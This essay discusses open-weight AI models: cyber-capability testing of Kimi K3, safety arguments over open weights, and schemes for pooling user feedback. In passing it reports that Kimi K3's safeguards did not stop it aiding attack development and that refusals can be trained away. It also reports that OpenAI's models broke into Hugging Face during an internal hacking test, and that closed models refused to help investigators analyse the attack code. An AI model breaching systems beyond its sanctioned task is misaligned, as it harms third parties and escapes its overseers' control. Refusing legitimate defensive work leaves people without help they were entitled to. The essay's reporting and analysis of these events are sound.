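The evidence on the danger is better. Hedlin reports that Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that leading open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability. That delay gives defenders some time to find and fix flaws before everyone can download an equally capable model.

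The institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested Kimi K3 together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), written before Moonshot published the model's weights, gives 27 July as the latest planned date for doing so. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at offensive tasks but ahead of every other open model tested, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks. Moonshot then published the weights as promised.

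With its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot tried a different safeguard. A model that has only learned to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, and users can often train the refusals away, so Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal reversed about a sixth of the gain (9.5 of 57.5 points). A model that is good at general programming seems to learn much of what it needs for hacking anyway. The result is still useful because it shows that a developer can reduce a dangerous ability before release, but a cut this small doesn't come close to meeting Amodei's objection.

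### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 also set off the largest public argument so far about restricting open models. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the model "rattled Silicon Valley" by approaching the performance of the leading American models. Reports followed that some US officials wanted to ban American businesses from using Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of companies replied with a letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The Next Web counted 25 signatories that day, and Willison (2026) counted 235 by 2 August in *Open letters about AI development*.

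OpenAI and Google did not sign at first but did so over the weekend, while Anthropic never signed. Chintala's theory about childhood is not much help in explaining the companies' positions, since two of them changed within three days. Commercial interest explains them better. Artzi notes that Nvidia gains when many firms train and run models and none is big enough to design its own chips, while open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic.

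The signatories repeated several of Chintala's arguments about access and concentrated power. They also addressed the objection he had skipped, acknowledging that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argued that attackers will use advanced AI regardless, so defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argued that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

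A break-in at Hugging Face that month supports both of their points. OpenAI's models broke in during an internal test of their hacking ability, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya stresses that open weights played no part in the attack. American closed models refused to help investigators analyse the attackers' code, so the investigators used GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, which reviewed more than 17,000 actions.

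Amodei accepted much of the letter. He called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good" and said Anthropic had never asked for a ban, which would not stop criminals because they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that attackers would benefit more in biology, because a capable model might quickly help someone make a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wanted mandatory tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

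This is a strong reply to the letter, because the Hugging Face case is about software, where a defender can often fix a flaw within days. It is also a strong reply to Chintala, because one can accept everything he said about students, bubbles and monopolies and still think that a model able to help make a pandemic virus should stay closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a similar rule, that how open a model is should depend on a rigorous assessment of its risks.

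Some defenders of open models would rather regulate what people do with them. Interconnects' *SB 1047, AI regulation, and unlikely allies for open models*, written during the 2024 fight over California's bill, argues for rules on the finished systems that companies deploy, on the grounds that closed systems had probably caused most of the harm up to then. A reader raised the monitoring problem in the comments, asking how anyone could enforce such rules, for instance on watermarking, against a person who runs the weights at home. Hedlin's answer is to make the models themselves safer. He wants the US government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet performance and safety standards, partly because a ban would leave the rest of the world to download Chinese models.

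Washington had not imposed a general ban by mid-October, though it was restricting government purchases of Chinese models, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It also had not adopted the universal testing that Amodei wanted. It had set up a voluntary review of powerful new models, but Hess (2026) reports in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that open-weight models from American companies were exempt.

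## The plan to pool users' feedback

Chintala thought open models were winning in most of the ways he cared about but had "a classic coordination problem". OpenAI trained GPT-4, ran it, and owned the chat window, so when someone marked an answer as bad, the feedback went to the company training the next model. Feedback on open models had no such path, because one company trained the model, hobbyists made dozens of variants, and users typed into front ends written by other people, such as Ollama. Chintala said these front ends didn't really have rating buttons. The hobbyists therefore kept training on the same few public collections of human preferences, which he considered too small and not diverse enough.

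Chintala guessed that people used open models, taken together, nearly as much as GPT, but that the feedback reaching open developers was "maybe less than 1% of the usage". He gave no source for either estimate.

### How the sinkhole would work

His remedy was a "centralized sinkhole" for feedback, a store where any program could log a piece of text with a positive or negative mark. Somebody with money, perhaps Hugging Face, would set it up. Volunteers would then write a rating button for each open-source front end and offer it to the project's owners. They would also approach companies whose closed apps ran on open models and point out that adding a button cost nothing. Researchers would filter the feedback because Chintala expected spam bots and called the store "the perfect way to inject your advertising product" into the next model. Developers would train on the filtered feedback, and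 the better models would attract more users, who would supply more feedback.

Chintala didn't describe the training step. DPO, the method he praised, can't use this feedback directly because it needs pairs of answers, and a feedback button records a rating for only one. Developers can train a second model to predict the ratings, or use KTO, a method for learning from unpaired ratings that Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues published a month before the interview. Either way, the log has to include the prompt. It should also record which model wrote the answer, because complaints about a small model's arithmetic errors don't help someone training a larger model that doesn't make them.

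Logging prompts would take away the privacy that people get from running a model at home. Filtering ratings would also be harder than it is for OpenAI, which can check a rating against the rest of an account's activity. A store that collected ratings from a hundred front ends would contain much less information about the people who gave them.

The numbers in this example are invented, but they show how the plan could pay off:

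| | Closed product | Open models, no store | Open models, top 100 front ends joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a day | 100 million | 90 million | 90 million |
| Share shown with a connected button | 100% | 5% | 60% |
| Share of those that users rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Ratings a day | 1,000,000 | 45,000 | 540,000 |
| Share kept after filtering | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Usable ratings a day | 900,000 | 31,500 | 378,000 |

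In this case the store would raise the open developers' supply of feedback from 3.5% to 42% of the closed company's, without anyone using open models more. But the closed company also gets ratings on only 1% of its answers. We can therefore learn little from Chintala's "less than 1%" unless we know how often ChatGPT's users rate answers. Cooper and Zafiroglu note in *Constraining Participation* (2024) that even the number of users who submit feedback is not public.

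### One website or a hundred front ends

Swyx named three projects that already gathered people's judgements. OpenAssistant, led by Yannic Kilcher, had asked volunteers to contribute through a website and had recently ended. Swyx said critics thought that people who go to a special site to give feedback don't represent ordinary users. He considered the other two projects more promising. LMSYS, a Berkeley group, ran an arena where visitors compared models' answers, and OpenRouter passed developers' requests to many models through one interface.

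Chintala called the LMSYS leaderboard the best available way to tell whether one model was better than another, but said it covered only a small part of real use. People don't go there for code completion like GitHub Copilot's or to chat with invented characters. Swyx replied that OpenRouter could capture such uses, though it didn't yet. Chintala expected open models to be built into thousands of products, so he doubted that one or two sites would ever collect much feedback. He said that signing up the top hundred front ends would already be "a substantial thing".

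Chintala didn't accept Alessio's distinction between reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI's stated goal, and making more useful products. He said people define AGI as something like AI powering 40% of the world's economic output, but nobody can say whether electricity powers 40% of it now. He expected continuous progress, in which each new model helps with a few more tasks and people adopt it because they notice the difference. He thought this suited open models because their users aren't tied to an account or ecosystem and switch when a better one appears.

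Users' freedom to switch models also weakens Chintala's plan, because they can leave an open model for a better closed one. A lead in feedback therefore wouldn't keep them for long. If the pooled feedback is public, OpenAI can also download it and add it to its own private feedback. Chintala didn't say how open developers would keep an advantage from data that everyone shares.

### ShareLM

A few months later, *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) described the closest thing to the sinkhole, a Chrome extension that records a person's conversations with a chatbot and lets them rate each one with a thumb up or down. It works with ChatGPT and two common interfaces for open models. Conversations stay on the user's computer for 24 hours, and the user can delete any of them during that time. The extension then sends the rest to a server, which tries to strip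 out names, addresses and phone numbers before the team publishes the conversations.

The collection holds over 2.3 million conversations with more than 40 models, but most come from datasets that already existed. One of these, WildChat, supplied over a million conversations with ChatGPT, so a large part of this open collection consists of conversations with a closed product. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the extension doesn't have many users. Ten testers rated its installation 4.8 out of 5 on average, so that doesn't seem to be the obstacle. Two similar projects for ChatGPT had already closed. The larger, ShareGPT, gathered over 400,000 conversations.

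ShareLM only partly tests Chintala's plan, because it relies on each person to find and install an extension, whereas he wanted the front ends to include the button from the start. The ShareLM team concedes that collecting conversations where the model runs would scale more easily. But someone would still have to persuade a hundred projects to send their users' conversations to a public store, and ShareLM offers no evidence on whether those projects would agree.

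### What the arena's data were worth

The LMSYS arena, also known as Chatbot Arena, attracted many users. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues studied about 2 million of these contests among 243 models, up to April 2025. They estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. This was partly because the arena showed some companies' models far more often. A company that served its own model also saw every prompt sent to it, while the developer of a model hosted by someone else could request only 20%.

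To test how useful the data were, the team fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 166,000 examples each. Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% and 70% of the three training sets. The team gave the copies 500 difficult prompts from ArenaHard, a test built from arena questions, and had GPT-4o compare their answers with Llama 3.1 8B's. The copies won 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9% of the time, respectively. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the arena data didn't help there.

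LMArena, which runs the arena, disputed both findings in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that open models made up 40.9% of the arena if open-weight models such as Llama were counted. This disagreement is mostly over labels, because Singh and colleagues had counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7%, which brings their own total to 38.6%. LMArena also objected, fairly, that ArenaHard can't show how much a model would gain on the arena itself, because it is a fixed test scored by an AI judge rather than by human votes. Many of the researchers behind the findings worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the arena.

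The study offers some support for Chintala's plan by showing that real users' conversations can help a model a great deal, though the experiment trained on samples of the conversations and did not test the positive and negative marks he proposed. The model improved on arena questions but not on MMLU, which fits his complaint that a single site covers only a small part of how people use models. A problem for his plan is that closed companies received 61.4% of the data from the arena, which was the nearest thing to a shared pool of feedback.

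### What one bit leaves out

A thumbs up or down carries at most one bit of information, so a developer can't tell from it whether an answer was false, rude or merely too long. In May 2023 Cooper and Zafiroglu surveyed 526 ChatGPT users, most of whom had given feedback. Of those who had, 76% had used the thumbs and only 29% had written comments. People who wrote comments mostly wanted to improve the product's performance, and social or ethical concerns were the least common of the listed motives. Cooper and Zafiroglu argue that the design encourages quick, private judgements about performance and discourages users from discussing answers with each other. Users also couldn't revise a rating after thinking about it.

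The sample was young, mostly male and unusually familiar with AI, so its percentages don't describe ChatGPT's users in general. The point about design still applies to the sinkhole, which would record even less than ChatGPT's comment box did. That limit matters most for Chintala's hope of aligning AI with all of humanity, since people who disagree about values need some way to explain why. Adding buttons might not be enough to get ratings, either. The 78 respondents who hadn't used ChatGPT's feedback features most often said it was because they didn't know about them.

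### Answers a program can check

In January 2025, less than a year after the interview, DeepSeek showed how much a model could improve on some tasks without anyone rating its answers. It released R1 along with R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned from problems whose answers a program could check, either by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or by running code against tests.

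Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. DeepSeek's method gives each answer an advantage of

(score − mean) ÷ standard deviation,

which is +1.73 for the correct answers and −0.58 for the wrong ones. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. On AIME, an American school mathematics contest, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 71%. DeepSeek still used models of human preferences to train the finished R1 on questions that no program could mark.

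The technique is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a name from a 2024 paper on the open model Tülu 3. Nathan Lambert, who worked on that model and writes the newsletter Interconnects, says that in 18 months, training after the initial text-prediction stage went from a fairly light process to the main source of progress (Lambert (2026), in *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*). Human ratings were therefore much less of a bottleneck for mathematics and programming than Chintala had expected. They remained important for tone, judgement and anything else that can't be checked against a correct answer.

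Users may be becoming important again for a different reason. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert argues that progress now depends more on access to real work, such as the jobs people give to the coding agents Claude Code and Codex. He considers this the first clear technical area in which closed companies could dominate, perhaps by training continuously on user feedback. A coding agent's maker can see whether the tests passed and whether the user kept the changes, which teaches it much more than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rating. If Lambert is right, Chintala was right that owning the product would give closed companies an advantage, but a store of text and ratings would capture only a small part of what those companies learn.

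### Copying a better model

Open developers could also train on a stronger model's answers, which was a cheaper substitute for collecting feedback. OpenAI had already used human judgements to shape GPT-4, so a model trained to imitate GPT-4 gained some of the benefit of that work without its developer collecting any ratings.

Chintala thought synthetic data made sense in subjects that already had good formal rules, such as mathematics, because a program could use the rules to generate examples for training a neural network. Training on checkable answers fits this idea well. But he was uneasy about training on GPT-4's output, which Nous Research was using to fine-tune open models. When swyx asked about this, Chintala said that calling the output synthetic data felt "disingenuous" if the aim was to copy GPT-4's behaviour. He added that society had no settled view of how much people may take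 from someone else's work. One bit might be fine, he said, but he didn't know about 20 bits, or 200.

His count of bits also explains why copying a model's answers works so well. If a developer asks GPT-4 which of two answers is better, each reply gives at most one bit, the same as a user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A full answer of several hundred words gives far more, and the developer can ask for another at any time.

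Chintala's current employer, Thinking Machines, has used this kind of help. According to Axios, it trained Inkling from scratch but used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase. This is easier to defend than copying GPT-4, because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights for others to build on. It also suggests that open developers can share progress through the models themselves, without a central store. However, somebody has to make the stronger model first, and Interconnects describes distillation as helpful to Chinese companies but "not a panacea".

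### The runaway effect

Chintala said that if the sinkhole were built, open models would have "a real chance" of "a runaway effect against OpenAI". He excluded Google, because so many people already used Android, Chrome and Gmail. Nobody has built a sinkhole on the scale he proposed, so the forecast is untested, and later events can only show how open models have done without one.

In early 2024 open models were well behind proprietary ones. The research firm SemiAnalysis combined four benchmarks into one score, on which Llama 2's largest version got 39.9 and GPT-3.5 Turbo got 75.7. By that measure, open models closed the gap in July 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B. That December DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, close to GPT-4o's 95.5.

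Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on an index of capability. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was still the best open model but was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day each day until somebody releases a better open model. Amazon Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Earlier releases ranged from 71 days behind for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1, so there is no clear sign that open models are catching up or falling further behind.

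Other measures also show a gap of months but differ on its size. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The real gap may therefore be larger than the public scores suggest. Raschka also notes that closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

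Open models look stronger in some usage figures. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reports that they handled 56% of the tokens (word pieces) that passed through Vercel's AI Gateway in August. On OpenRouter, Chinese models processed at least 111 trillion of 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*. That figure groups models by their developers' nationality, however, and some Chinese models are closed.

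Both services mainly serve developers who are choosing among many models, so their data leaves out people who use the ChatGPT app. Token counts also don't measure how many people use a model, since one automated job can use more tokens than thousands of conversations. They don't track a model's ability either. In OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings* for the week to 7 December, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 processed 77.8 trillion tokens, while the more capable Kimi K3.1 Pro processed about 5 trillion.

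Even among developers, these services cover only part of the market. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". He reports that Fireworks, one of the companies founded by Chintala's former colleagues, serves over 40 trillion tokens a day through customers' customised models alone. That is more than OpenRouter's 210 trillion a week, which averages 30 trillion a day.

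The figures suggest that open models didn't need pooled feedback to stay close to the leaders. A shared store of feedback might still have shortened the lag or helped with qualities that benchmarks measure badly. Scattered volunteers didn't overcome the coordination problem. DeepSeek and Moonshot train their own models and run their own chat apps, so they can collect feedback much as OpenAI does and still publish the weights.
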